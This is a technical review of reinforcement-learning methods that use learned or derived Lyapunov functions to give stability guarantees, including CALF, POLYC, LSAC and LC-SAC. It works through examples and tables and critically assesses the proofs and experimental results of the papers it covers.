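The theorem averages over the states of an infinitely long run, and its proof equates their distribution with the *stationary distribution*, which a further step leaves unchanged. Under that distribution, L(next) and L(now) have the same average, provided it is finite, so the left-hand side is zero. The inequality can then hold only if the long-run average cost is zero, which is what the theorem was supposed to establish. The condition is therefore no easier to check than convergence itself.

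The proof also assumes that one bound on the state's probability density holds at all times. When the state converges to a single point, its density there grows without limit, so for stabilising tasks the assumption contradicts the result it is used to prove.

Real training data are finite, and over a finite run the changes in L add up to its last value minus its first. A large fall at the start can therefore satisfy the constraint even if the state never settles. Suppose L and the cost are both x², and the state jumps from 10 to 1 and then alternates between −1 and 1 forever. Over T steps, L falls by 99 and the costs add up to 99 + T. With α₃ = 0.1, the constraint holds on any run of up to 891 steps.

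L can also rise sharply in a few states even when it falls on average. LAC's memory includes steps taken under earlier policies, which visited different states, so the average change in L computed from it may differ from the average under the current policy. The constraint therefore works as a training signal, and the evidence that LAC's policies are stable comes from the simulated runs. Finite-sample guarantees also require a bound on the sampling error.

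*H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) presents an earlier, robust variant. It trains a third network, the disturber, alongside the actor and the Lyapunov critic. The disturber generates disturbances, so the actor trains against adversarial disturbances as well as random noise.

Another variant requires only that the state end up within a fixed distance of the target, a property called *uniform ultimate boundedness*. *Model Free Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantee* (Tian, 2019), a master's thesis from the same research group, uses it to keep a system inside a safe region. L must decrease only in the shell between an inner and an outer sublevel set. In continuous time, a state that starts in the shell then reaches the inner set in finite time and stays there. This suits a learned critic, whose errors matter most near the target, but L must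 still decrease at every state in the shell.

### Penalising the critic: an unstable reactor

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor* (Torraca Neto, Capron and colleagues, 2025) constrains the critic, whereas LAC constrains the policy. The controller keeps a simulated reactor, which turns one chemical into another, at a chosen temperature by setting the temperature of the cooling water between 250 and 350 kelvin. The reward is minus the squared temperature error, so the value function should be negative, and the paper uses minus the value function as the Lyapunov candidate.

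They add two penalties to the critic's training loss. One applies when the estimated value is positive. The exact value never is, since no reward is positive, so this penalty only corrects estimation errors. The other is meant to make the candidate fall over time. In three of the four algorithms (SAC, DDPG and TD3, which all learn from stored steps) it has the form

λ × max(0, previous Q − current Q),

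where Q is the critic's estimate for a state and an action.

The "previous Q" in this formula is the estimate for the same stored steps at the previous training update. The penalty therefore compares two versions of the critic at the same state, whereas the decrease condition compares one function at two successive states. A critic could fully satisfy the penalty while the reactor's temperature rose uncontrollably. For the fourth algorithm, PPO, which learns only from fresh runs, both penalties in the printed loss have the opposite signs to those in the description.

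Even a correct penalty of this kind would make the critic look like a Lyapunov function without making the policy stabilise the reactor. The critic is meant to estimate the current policy's cost, and if that policy is unstable, an accurate estimate should not fall along the reactor's trajectory.

Torraca Neto and colleagues nevertheless report better control. They tested each policy on 20 new episodes with measurement noise rising from zero to 0.5%, and changed the target temperature halfway through. With the penalties, all four algorithms earned higher rewards and showed less overshoot and variation. This may be because the second penalty damps downward revisions of the critic and so steadies training. The penalised versions also had two extra settings to tune.

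Changing the target temperature raises the cost at once, so the Lyapunov candidate has to jump. The penalised PPO and SAC critics showed larger spikes at that moment, and Torraca Neto and colleagues suggest relaxing the penalties during the change.

### Accepting only critics that fall

Pavel Osinenko's group takes a stricter approach. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method in which the learner may act only while its critic passes a Lyapunov-like test, and a backup controller acts the rest of the time. *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues, 2024) extends CALF to systems with randomness and tries it on a wheeled robot.

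CALF remembers the critic's value at its last accepted update. At every step it looks for new critic weights that fit the observed costs and also meet two requirements at the present state and action:

- the new critic's value is below the remembered one by at least a fixed amount ν;
- it lies between two multiples of the squared distance to the target.

If such weights exist, CALF accepts them, records the new value and lets the learner choose the next action. If none exist, it keeps the old critic and applies the backup controller's action. CALF tries again at the next step, so control can return to the learner once the backup controller has brought the state closer to the target.

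The test compares the new critic's value at the new state with the old critic's value at an old state. The value may therefore fall because the estimate has changed, even if the state has moved away from the target. The lower bound on the value limits this effect. It is a multiple of the squared distance to the target, so a distant state can never have a very small value.

The proof is a counting argument like Perkins and Barto's. The remembered value starts at some number Q₀, drops by at least ν with each accepted update, and cannot go below zero, so CALF can accept at most Q₀/ν updates. After the last one, the backup controller acts alone forever. The long-run guarantee therefore comes from the backup controller, and the learner can only delay when it takes effect. "Reaching" the target is also a weak property here, because the state must come arbitrarily close again and again but does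 not have to stay there.

Yaremenko and colleagues state that if the backup controller fails with probability at most η from any start, then CALF also fails with probability at most η. This holds when η is zero, but otherwise the proof has a gap, because it assumes that knowing which acceptance is the last gives no information about what follows. Suppose the backup controller has a 10% chance of getting stuck each time it crosses one stretch of ground. If the learner twice drives the robot back to the start of that stretch, the three crossings raise the chance of failure to 27%.

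The robot, a TurtleBot3 Burger, cannot slide sideways. It had to travel from one corner of a small area to the origin, and a patch on the direct route slowed it to a centimetre per second. Yaremenko and colleagues trained each learner for at least 40 simulated episodes, with 20 random seeds, and replayed the best episodes on the real robot.

CALF reached the target in every episode, while PPO did so in at most 30% and a version of CALF without the backup controller in about half. The result without the backup controller suggests that the test on the critic was not enough to get the robot to the target reliably. CALF also had a lower cost than the backup controller and came close to a planner that used a model of the robot and looked ten steps ahead.

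The perfect success rate is an experimental result that the theorem does not explain. With the published settings, ν is one millionth and Q₀ is at least 0.2, which allows at least 200,000 acceptances. An episode has about 500 steps, so the learner could have stayed in control throughout without breaking any of the method's rules.

### CALF without a backup controller

A version from October 2026 drops the backup controller but needs an exact model. Osinenko (2026), in *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, lets the critic's parameters θ change continuously while the system runs. The critic V(x, θ) then changes for two reasons:

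rate of change of V = (part due to the state's motion) + (part due to the change in θ).

At each moment, the method considers only parameter changes that keep θ within fixed bounds and make V fall at a required rate, and picks the one closest to a preferred change. Changing θ can compensate when the state briefly moves the wrong way, but not forever, because V has a positive lower bound at every state other than the target. If a suitable change exists at every moment, the state converges.

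It is easy to check whether a suitable critic weight θ exists at a given moment, but hard to guarantee that one will exist later. In Osinenko's counterexample, the state x changes at the rate x + u, the critic is V = θx², the controller is u = −2θx, and θ lies between 0.1 and 1. At θ = 0.75 the controller stabilises the system and V falls. At θ = 0.1 the controller is too weak, so x grows and V rises at the rate 0.16x². Only a lower θ could offset the rise, and θ is already at its minimum. The learner can therefore get stuck at a critic that fails even when the family of critics includes one that works.

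Osinenko tested the method on a simulated cart that must swing up a pole and balance it with a force of at most 12 newtons. The critic has 101 adjustable parameters. With the force updated every 2 milliseconds, the controller settled the system from all 600 random starts and passed the numerical checks on V each time. The simulation has no friction, noise or model error, and the track is endless.

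Osinenko's certificate covers only states within roughly a hundred-millionth of the target in suitably scaled units, and he says it is not a practical estimate of the region of attraction. The evidence for the swing-up comes from the simulations.

He also compared the controller with nonlinear model-predictive control, which repeatedly uses the model to plan ahead, in this case over three seconds. Both controllers settled the system from all 100 starts in which the pole hung almost straight down. The figures are medians, and the processor time comes from a separate benchmark on six starts.

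| | Continuous-time CALF | Model-predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1,209 | 420 |
| Settling time | 8.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Greatest distance of the cart from the origin | 6.0 m | 1.8 m |
| Processor time per simulated second | 0.23 s | 0.38 s |

CALF needed less computation but cost nearly three times as much, and few laboratory tracks would give the cart six metres on one side.

A variant that updated the force every 4 milliseconds passed all 20 development tests but failed on new starting states. In one of 300 runs, V violated the decrease condition by a wide margin, although the pole still settled. In a continuous simulation of the same control law, one of 200 runs reached a point where no allowed parameter change could make V fall fast enough. The variant also changed a penalty in the control law, so the slower updates may not be the only cause.

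## Training a separate network as the candidate

If the critic also serves as the Lyapunov candidate, the reward has to measure distance from the target, which many useful rewards do not do. A walking robot might be rewarded for forward speed, and the expected total reward then does not measure how close the robot is to falling over. Some methods therefore keep the critic for the reward and train a second network as the candidate V, so engineers can choose the reward freely.

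The drawback of this freedom is that the second network's output is not guaranteed to decrease along the system's trajectories. By definition, an undiscounted value function decreases at each step by that step's cost, but any decrease in a separate network's output has to be learned from data.

### Origins in control with known equations

The training loss comes from work on systems with known equations of motion. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018), Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a network to estimate the region of attraction of a fixed controller. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained V and the controller together, alternating between a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts both functions by gradient descent to reduce violations of Lyapunov's conditions at a set of sampled states. The falsifier, a constraint solver, searches the whole region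 for states that violate the conditions and adds them to the sampled states.

The loop ends when the solver finds no more counterexamples. The solver cannot miss a real violation, so the conditions then hold throughout the region, apart from a small ball around the target that the search excludes. *Neural Lyapunov Redesign* (2021) also alternates between fitting V to the current controller and changing the controller to enlarge the stable region.

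Model-free reinforcement learning can borrow the loss but not the falsifier, because the solver needs the equations.

### The Lyapunov risk

Chang and colleagues call their loss the *Lyapunov risk*. For a batch of sampled states s, it is

risk = average of [max(0, −V(s)) + max(0, D(s))] + V(0)²,

where D(s) is the rate at which V changes at s. The first term penalises negative values of V, the second penalises any rise, and the third pulls V towards zero at the target. With known equations, D follows from the gradient of V. Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, estimate it from two successive recorded states instead:

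D(s) = [V(s′) − V(s)] / Δt,

where s′ is the next state and Δt the time between them.

Take the cart under the policy u = −p − 2v, with Δt = 0.1, and suppose a half-trained network currently computes V = p² + v² − 0.05. Three transitions give:

| From (p, v) | To | V(now) | V(next) | Positivity term | Decrease term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, −0.1) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
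| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.11, 0.07) | −0.03 | −0.033 | 0.03 | 0 |

The terms average 0.0433, and V(0)² adds 0.0025, so the risk is 0.0458. Gradient descent will raise V near the target and lower it at (1, −0.1) relative to (1, 0), as the cross term did in the earlier sections. The loss clips each transition separately, so the large fall in the second row does not offset the rise in the first. It would in the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC) of the previous section, which averages the changes first.

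Every true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so does a useless network that outputs zero everywhere. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) discourages such flat functions by penalising V near the target unless it grows with distance, with the option of also requiring V to fall by a minimum amount at each step.

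More penalties mean more weights to set, and *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) argues that balancing all three conditions in one loss is very difficult. One alternative is to build the first and third conditions into the network. For any network g and a small positive ε, the function

V(x) = max(0, g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖₁

is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the state variables. Training then only has to make V decrease.

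### Almost Lyapunov critics

Chang and Gao add the risk to proximal policy optimization (PPO) and call the result POLYC. It starts with random networks for the policy, the reward critic and V, and then repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and record the transitions.
2. Adjust V by gradient descent to reduce the risk on those transitions.
3. Update the policy and the reward critic, with V held fixed.

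PPO updates a policy using the *advantage* A of each action, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the critic expected from that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and PPO limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. POLYC replaces A with

(1 − β)A + β min(0, −D(s)),

where β lies between 0 and 1. Suppose β = 0.5 and A = 0.3. If V rises at a rate of 0.1, as in the table's first row, the new advantage is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. If V rises at 0.5, the advantage becomes −0.10 and PPO makes the action less likely. A fall in V earns no bonus, so the reward alone decides between two actions that both lower V. An action that raises V can still win if its reward is high enough.

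Chang and Gao also tried adjusting β during training and saw little difference. Their published rule has the wrong sign for this purpose because it reduces β when V rises on average.

Their V is an ordinary network whose architecture does not force its output to be positive, and they credit this freedom for better results than LAC. The two methods also differ in the policy's objective and the underlying algorithm, so the comparison does not show whether this freedom caused the improvement.

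**What "almost" permits.** Without the equations of motion, Chang and Gao cannot expect V to fall at every state. They rely on a theorem that Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky published in 2020 for continuous-time systems. Consider the states where V lies between c₁ and c₂. At most of them V must fall faster than aV per second, for some positive a. In scattered patches it may fall more slowly or even rise, as long as the rate of rise stays under a bound and no connected patch has a volume above ε. If ε is small enough, a state that starts with V a little below c₂ ends up with V at most c₁ + r, where

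r = hε^(1/n) + gε,

n is the number of state variables, and h and g are constants of the system. Roughly, the state leaves a small patch before V can rise much. It cannot come to rest in one either, because V would fall too slowly in a whole neighbourhood of any resting point, and that neighbourhood would be larger than the theorem allows.

The guarantee is that the state comes close to the inner sublevel set, which is weaker than convergence to the target. It also weakens quickly as the number of state variables, n, grows. For patches with a volume ε of one millionth, ε^(1/n) is 0.001 with two state variables and 0.32 with twelve.

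One can check the condition by dividing the region into cells and evaluating D at the centre of each. Making the cells small enough that D cannot change much within one requires a bound on how fast D varies, and samples alone do not provide it. A system with twelve variables would also need 10^12 cells at ten cells per variable. Chang and Gao report neither the constants for such a bound nor the number of cells for any of their systems, so their checks are better read as strong numerical evidence than as proofs.

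Chang and Gao tested POLYC in simulation against PPO, SAC and LAC, mostly by plotting sample runs. All four methods brought an inverted pendulum upright. POLYC and LAC did so without letting it fall through the bottom, while SAC and PPO let it swing down first.

The learned functions differed more. POLYC's V had a sublevel set with only a few scattered violations of the Lyapunov conditions, near the centre. LAC's V decreased over more of the state space but had more violations close to the target. When Chang and Gao fitted a V to the plain PPO policy, the violations were so widespread that they found no region that met the almost Lyapunov conditions. The quadratic function from a linear design also failed as a Lyapunov function for POLYC's policy, although the policy worked.

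The quadrotor task has twelve state variables and four rotor speeds to control. On it, POLYC learned to follow a horizontal path, but LAC did not learn a working controller. In a car-steering task, every method followed the training path, but POLYC did better than the others on an unseen one.

A separate network can be useful for Walker and Hopper, two simulated legged robots. They are rewarded for moving forward as fast as possible, so LAC does not apply. Chang and Gao left the reward unchanged and trained V only to keep the joints near an upright posture. Over five random seeds, POLYC typically learned faster than PPO and about as fast as SAC, and its robots held a better posture.

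### Learning V from stored data

POLYC needs a lot of data because V applies to one closed loop. When the policy changes, old transitions no longer show where the system would go. On the cart, V = p² + (p + v)² is a certificate for the policy u = −p − 2v. The memory might still hold a step from an earlier policy that chose u = +1 at (1, 0), which moved the cart to (1, 0.1) and raised V from 2 to 2.21. The Lyapunov risk would include this step as a violation, and training on it would distort a correct V, even though the current policy would choose u = −1 and lower V to 1.81. POLYC therefore needs fresh runs after each policy update, while SAC can reuse a stored step many times.

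Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the conflict by letting the function depend on the action too. Their network L(s, a) changes at the rate

D(s, a) = [L(s′, π(s′)) − L(s, a)] / Δt,

where π(s′) is the action that the *current* policy would take at s′. LAC treats its critic the same way. The stored step from s to s′ under action a remains a fact about the system, whichever policy chose a. In the cart example, L can assign 2.5 to the bad action u = +1 at (1, 0) and 2 to the current policy's action u = −1, so the old step no longer contradicts the certificate. Averaging L over the current policy's actions at each state gives the candidate V.

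The method still has to generalise, because the decrease condition matters at the current policy's actions and the memory may contain few steps like them. If the policy now takes actions at s that have never been tried there, the data do not show whether L falls. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that data from old policies introduce a bias, but they do not study its size.

Gill and Constantiescu also replace D with D + μ in the decrease term, so that L must fall at a rate of at least μ. If the system converges exponentially, no function can meet this requirement all the way to the target, because L would reach zero within L/μ seconds, before the state reached the target. Some violations therefore always remain in training, so they judge stability by the loss without μ. Even if that loss is zero, it covers only the sampled transitions.

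LSAC adds the decrease term to SAC as a penalty, β max(0, D + μ), in the policy's loss. LPPO adds it to PPO by including β min(0, −(D + μ)) in the advantage.

| | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| New method | LSAC | LPPO |
| Compared with | SAC, LAC, POLYC, PPO | POLYC, PPO |
| State variables | 3 | 13 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 10 |
| Return | highest of the five within 100,000 steps | about equal to POLYC, slightly above PPO |
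| Speed of learning | fastest | faster than POLYC |
| Sample run after training | closest to upright | closest to the reference path |

LSAC's function also had the fewest violations along simulated pendulum runs. This supports the case for stored data, since LSAC reuses old steps and POLYC does not. LPPO's lead over POLYC on the quadrotor must come from something else, such as the minimum rate μ, the different form of V or the tuning, because LPPO clears its memory before each batch and learns V only from fresh runs. Gill and Constantiescu tuned β and μ by hand, tested only in simulation and gave no stability theorem for either algorithm.

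### Fitting V to a policy that keeps changing

Each policy update can invalidate V, and each update to V changes the policy's penalties. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that joint training from randomly initialized networks often fails to converge, even when the system's equations are known and V is positive by construction. A random controller may make the system unstable, in which case no valid V exists.

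They therefore train in three phases. They first train the controller to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard linear design for the system near its target. They then hold the controller fixed and train V to decrease under it. In the last phase, they train both together. Chang and colleagues also start their controller from a linear-quadratic regulator, but they initialize V randomly. Both approaches need a model of the system near the target, which a model-free learner does not have.

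A model-free learner also has to cope with noise. Kushwaha and Biron list estimating D as an open problem because the estimate is sensitive to noise and step size. Dividing by a short Δt magnifies any error in V, so errors of 0.001 in each value can shift D by 0.2 when Δt is 0.01. Clipping decreases to zero makes noise look like instability. Suppose V changes by −0.4 or +0.2 with equal probability. It falls by 0.1 on average, but the clipped changes average +0.1, so training keeps changing a V that already falls in expectation.

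### Violations that samples miss

The policy learns to decrease V even if V has a local minimum away from the target. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state variable x, which changes at the rate u − x(x − P)(x − Q). The learned candidate is V = x² + sin²(πx), which is zero at the target, x = 0, and positive elsewhere, but has a local maximum at P ≈ 0.56 and a local minimum at Q ≈ 0.90. If the controller outputs u = 0 for positive x, V decreases at every positive x except P and Q. Random samples will almost never land on those points, so the loss on positive states is zero. But every run that starts above P ends at Q instead of the target.

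Requiring V to fall at a minimum rate helps, because V falls slowly around P and Q and samples can land there. Zhong and colleagues argue that such requirements and retraining on counterexamples reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

Their own remedy restricts the shape of V. PolarNet passes the state through a smooth, reversible map that leaves the target in place, and V is the squared distance between the mapped state and the target. This V has no local minimum other than the target. PLNet, one of the designs that Ledesma Martin and Pauli test, also limits how much the map can stretch or shrink distances, which keeps V between two fixed multiples of the original state's squared distance from the target. Neither design guarantees that V decreases as the system runs, so the decrease condition still needs checking.

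**Searching for counterexamples.** A gradient search takes less computation than a full solver. It starts from random states and follows the gradient of V(next) − V(now) uphill, towards the worst violation nearby. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) stores the states it finds this way and retrains on them. Any violation shows that V is wrong, but the search can miss violations by stopping at a local peak, so finding none doesn't prove that the condition holds. The solvers in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) either certify the condition over a region or return a counterexample.

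Ledesma Martin and Pauli use gradient search during training and run a solver after each round. They add any violations the solver finds to the next round's training data. The table gives averages over five seeds, except for the number of rounds, which is averaged over successful runs only.

| Candidate | Pendulum: rounds | Pendulum: certified area | Path tracking: rounds | Path tracking: certified area |
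|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.4 | 40 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| Plain network, positivity built in | 9.4 | 25 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| PLNet | 1.0 | 132 | 1.4 | 13.6 |
| Fixed quadratic form | 1.0 | 60 | 1.0 | 12.1 |

PLNet's tighter control over the shape of V made certification easier, but building positivity into the plain network did not. The quadratic form beat both plain networks, so a more flexible V is not necessarily better. These are also easy systems, with two state variables each, and the pendulum's motor can exert about eight times the torque needed to hold it against gravity.

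None of this applies directly to model-free learning, because both kinds of search need to compute the next state from any given state, and a robot without a model has only the transitions it has made.

Close to the target, the changes in V become too small for a network to resolve. With the cart's certificate, V is around 10^−8 at a distance of 0.0001, and one step lowers it by around 10^−9. A network that works with numbers near 1 in single precision makes rounding errors of about 10^−7. Chang and colleagues and Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore exclude a small ball around the target from their checks. Ledesma Martin and Pauli concede that this does not establish asymptotic stability. Their result on the certified areas assumes that V falls everywhere except at the target, so convergence to the target still depends on what happens inside the ball.

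### Outside the training data

A learner collects data from the states its policy visits. As the policy improves, a balancing robot spends more time near upright and provides fewer examples of recovering from a large tilt. Kushwaha and Biron warn that learned certificates may look valid on the training data but fail elsewhere. A disturbance can push the system into the states where V has had the least training.

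When the system's equations are known, one can measure how far beyond its training region a learned V remains valid. Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarged the checked region ring by ring, without retraining, until the solver could no longer certify a ring. In the path-tracking task, they trained on states with both variables between −3 and 3. PLNet was certified out to 4.0 on average and the quadratic form out to 6.4. The quadratic form also had the larger final certified area, 56 compared with 24, although PLNet's was larger within the training region.

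The guarantee covers only a sublevel set that fits inside the training region. On the pendulum, PLNet's certified area is 132, less than a quarter of the training square's 576.

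## Deriving the candidate from a learned linear model

For a linear system with quadratic costs, a matrix equation gives V directly, so nobody has to design it or train a network to represent it. The equation requires a model of the system, but if a robot's equations of motion are unknown, a single least-squares calculation can fit a linear model to its transitions.

*LC-SAC* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) fits a linear model to recorded data, solves the equation for V, and then trains soft actor-critic (SAC) with a penalty on actions that raise V in the model. V stays fixed during training, so the policy does not have to adapt to a changing candidate. But the method tests the decrease condition only in the learned model, so if that model is wrong, a policy can pass the test and still fail on the real system.

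### Lifting the state

Few robots follow linear equations, but extra variables can sometimes turn a nonlinear system into a linear one. Shang, Haseli and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems*, give an example with two state variables and a control input u:

x₁(next) = x₁ + x₂² + u
x₂(next) = 0.9x₂

The square makes the first equation nonlinear. Now treat x₂² as a third variable, w. Since x₂ shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step, w shrinks to 0.81 of its value, and the equations become linear:

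x₁(next) = x₁ + w + u
x₂(next) = 0.9x₂
w(next) = 0.81w

Control theorists call this *lifting*. The lifted state is z = g(x), where g is the list of chosen functions. The theory goes back to Bernard Koopman's 1931 work. For any system without control inputs, the operation that takes a function of the state to its value one step later is linear, even if the system is not. But an exact linear description usually needs infinitely many functions.

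In practice, one picks a finite list and accepts some error. *Extended dynamic mode decomposition* (EDMD) evaluates the functions at every recorded state and finds the matrices A and B that minimise the sum of squared errors in

z(next) ≈ Az + Bu.

For LC-SAC, Kushwaha and Biron collect the data with a PID controller, a standard feedback controller that already works on the task, and add random noise to its actions. Without noise, the data may not show how the state and the action separately affect the next state. Suppose the true system is x(next) = 1.2x + u and the controller always chooses u = −0.8x. Every recorded step then has x(next) = 0.4x. A model of the form x(next) = ax + bu fits these steps with the true values a = 1.2 and b = 1, but it fits them equally well with a = 0.4 and b = 0, which describes a system that needs no control. Only variation in u at the same x can distinguish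 the two models, and the noise provides that variation.

They lift the *tracking error*, the robot's state minus the reference state it should be in. The lifted state contains the error variables and a few *radial functions*, each of which depends only on the distance from a chosen centre. A clustering algorithm places the centres where the data are. One model serves both cart-pole tasks, and each of the four drone tasks has its own.

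| Model | State variables | Lifted variables | Recorded transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 7 | 4,207 |
| 2D drone, stabilisation | 6 | 9 | 6,265 |
| 2D drone, tracking | 6 | 22 | 15,000 |
| 3D drone, stabilisation | 12 | 17 | 12,312 |
| 3D drone, tracking | 12 | 17 | 38,702 |

### Solving for V

Give each step the cost z′Qz + u′Ru, where the prime marks a transposed vector and the matrices Q and R set the price of error and of control effort. For a linear model, the lowest possible total cost from z is a quadratic form, V(z) = z′Pz. The matrix P solves the *discrete algebraic Riccati equation*:

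P = Q + A′PA − A′PB(R + B′PB)⁻¹B′PA.

A system with one variable shows where this comes from. Let a = 1.2 and b = q = r = 1, so that the state grows by 20% a step without control. The lowest total cost is the cost of the present step plus the lowest total from the next state:

Px² = minimum over u of [x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −1.2Px/(1 + P). Putting this back in and dividing by x² leaves

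P = 1 + 1.44P/(1 + P), or P² − 1.44P − 1 = 0.

The positive solution is P ≈ 1.95. The best action is then u ≈ −0.79x, and the next state is about 0.41x, so each step cuts V to about 17% of its value.

V is an undiscounted value function, so under the best controller it falls at each step by exactly that step's cost, as with the critics described earlier. Here the calculation is exact for the model and happens once, before training starts. It takes very little compute because there are at most 22 lifted variables.

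### Penalising the worst quarter

During training, LC-SAC draws 256 stored states at a time. The current policy picks an action u at each one, the model predicts the next lifted state, and the violation is

max(0, V(Az + Bu) − (1 − η)V(z)).

In the one-variable example with η = 0, the action u = 0.1 at x = 1 gives a predicted next state of 1.3. V rises from 1.95 to 3.30, so the violation is 1.35. The derivative of the violation with respect to u is 2P × 1.3 ≈ 5.1. Because it is positive, the optimiser lowers u, and its size determines how strongly.

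Unlike Chang and Gao's POLYC, LC-SAC can reuse old data freely. It needs only the stored state, because the model predicts the outcome of any action.

LC-SAC then averages only the worst 25% of the violations, 64 out of 256, so the penalty depends only on the states where V rises most. Statisticians call this average the *conditional value at risk*. If eight samples had violations of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the ordinary average would be 0.16, but the average of the worst two would be 0.6.

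A Lagrangian penalty adds this tail average, T, to the actor's loss with a weight λ. After each update,

λ ← λ + 0.001 × (T − 0.000001),

with λ kept between 0 and 50. Both the penalty and the changes in λ phase in gradually, over the first 50,000 updates for the cart-pole and 2D drone and the first 100,000 for the 3D drone.

With these settings, the weight λ can rise but hardly fall. Once the phase-in is over, a single update with T = 0.1 raises λ by 0.0001. An update with no violations lowers it by 10⁻⁹, so undoing that increase takes 100,000 such updates, and training lasts only 200,000 to 400,000 steps. Even when λ is large, the penalty has no effect at states where V already falls, because the violation there is zero.

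### Results on six tasks

Kushwaha and Biron tested LC-SAC in simulation on a cart-pole, a drone moving in a vertical plane and a drone in three dimensions. Each had to hold a fixed position in one task and follow a moving reference in the other. They compared four algorithms with five random seeds each, 120 runs in all:

- plain SAC;
- LC-SAC;
- LC-SAC-Mean, which averages all the violations and drops the gradual phase-in;
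- a reward-shaping variant, which has no constraint and adds a multiple of V(now) − γV(next) to the reward.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each run's best evaluation score, with the change in the mean relative to SAC.

| Task | SAC | LC-SAC | LC-SAC-Mean | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, stabilisation | 105.8 ± 52 | 110.2 ± 44 (+4%) | 131.7 ± 1 (+25%) | 130.1 ± 1 (+23%) |
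| Cart-pole, tracking | 112.9 ± 52 | 115.8 ± 43 (+3%) | 140.5 ± 1 (+24%) | 137.1 ± 3 (+21%) |
| 2D drone, stabilisation | 123.9 ± 16 | 113.1 ± 15 (−9%) | 115.8 ± 15 (−7%) | 67.4 ± 39 (−46%) |
| 2D drone, tracking | 195.6 ± 11 | 180.5 ± 14 (−8%) | 188.7 ± 7 (−4%) | 45.9 ± 41 (−77%) |
| 3D drone, stabilisation | 165.7 ± 23 | 150.8 ± 5 (−9%) | 146.0 ± 16 (−12%) | 11.9 ± 12 (−93%) |
| 3D drone, tracking | 147.3 ± 10 | 125.5 ± 7 (−15%) | 135.9 ± 14 (−8%) | 8.2 ± 2 (−94%) |

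In the table, both constrained versions gained return on both cart-pole tasks, including tracking, and lost return on all four drone tasks, including stabilisation. Whether the constraint helped therefore depended on the system. These results do not support Kushwaha and Biron's conclusion that the constraint helps or does no harm in stabilisation and reduces return somewhat in tracking.

The gains on the cart-pole depend on very few runs. Kushwaha and Biron attribute SAC's low average to collapsed runs, with scores as low as 1.7. If one of the five stabilisation runs scored 1.7, the other four must have averaged 131.8 to give the mean of 105.8, which also reproduces the standard deviation of 52. LC-SAC-Mean has the same score as those four runs, so its 25% gain would come from having no failed runs where SAC had one. LC-SAC also had a failed run.

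They also claim that the constraint makes training more repeatable. Its effect on the spread of scores is mixed. LC-SAC's standard deviation is higher than SAC's in 2D tracking (14 against 11), and LC-SAC-Mean's is higher in 3D tracking (14 against 10). Five runs also give a poor estimate of spread. For normally distributed scores, one standard deviation must be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. LC-SAC meets that threshold only in 3D stabilisation, where the standard deviation fell from 23 to 5. LC-SAC-Mean meets it on the two cart-pole tasks, but the failed runs there make the scores far from normal.

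LC-SAC's clearest effect on return is the 15% loss in 3D tracking, well outside the variation between seeds. Its other losses, of 8% or 9%, could be due to chance.

The trained policies did not satisfy the constraint, even in the model. LC-SAC's violations settled at about 0.008 on the cart-pole and 0.099 in 3D tracking, and LC-SAC-Mean's at 0.004 and 0.020, all thousands of times the tolerance of 0.000001. These numbers depend on the scale of V, so they do not measure how serious each violation was.

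Kushwaha and Biron's 3D tracking figures are evidence against their claim that averaging the worst quarter of a batch reduces the largest violations. The worst quarter can average at most four times the overall mean, so for LC-SAC-Mean it averaged at most 0.080. For LC-SAC it averaged at least 0.099, whether that figure describes the whole batch or only its tail.

The reward-shaping variant did well on the cart-pole but failed on the drones. Its average violation over the last 20,000 steps was 2,711 in 2D tracking, and peak violations exceeded 100,000 on the 3D tasks. Kushwaha and Biron blame the automatic choice of the shaping weight, which let the shaping term overwhelm the task reward, yet they conclude that a hard constraint is essential.

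A badly scaled weight could explain the collapse on its own. López and Fridovich-Keil's shaping term, which was built differently, sped up learning on a ten-variable drone. In theory, potential-based shaping of the kind tested here leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it cannot act as a constraint. LC-SAC's own constraint is only a penalty, so a policy can break it if the reward is high enough.

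### What the model's guarantee leaves out

Kushwaha and Biron state that their stability result holds for the surrogate model, and that extending it to the real system requires a separate analysis of the model's error. Even for the surrogate, the result is weaker than they claim. All the experiments use η = 0, which requires only that V(next) ≤ V(now). As the opening section showed, this condition does not guarantee asymptotic stability, although they say it does. In the one-variable example, u = −0.2x keeps the state constant forever, and the penalty is zero.

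The argument that training reduces violations is also local. It applies to a small gradient step on the penalty alone, at one sample. The actual update also follows the reward, and because one network sets the actions at all states, reducing the violation at one state can increase it at another.

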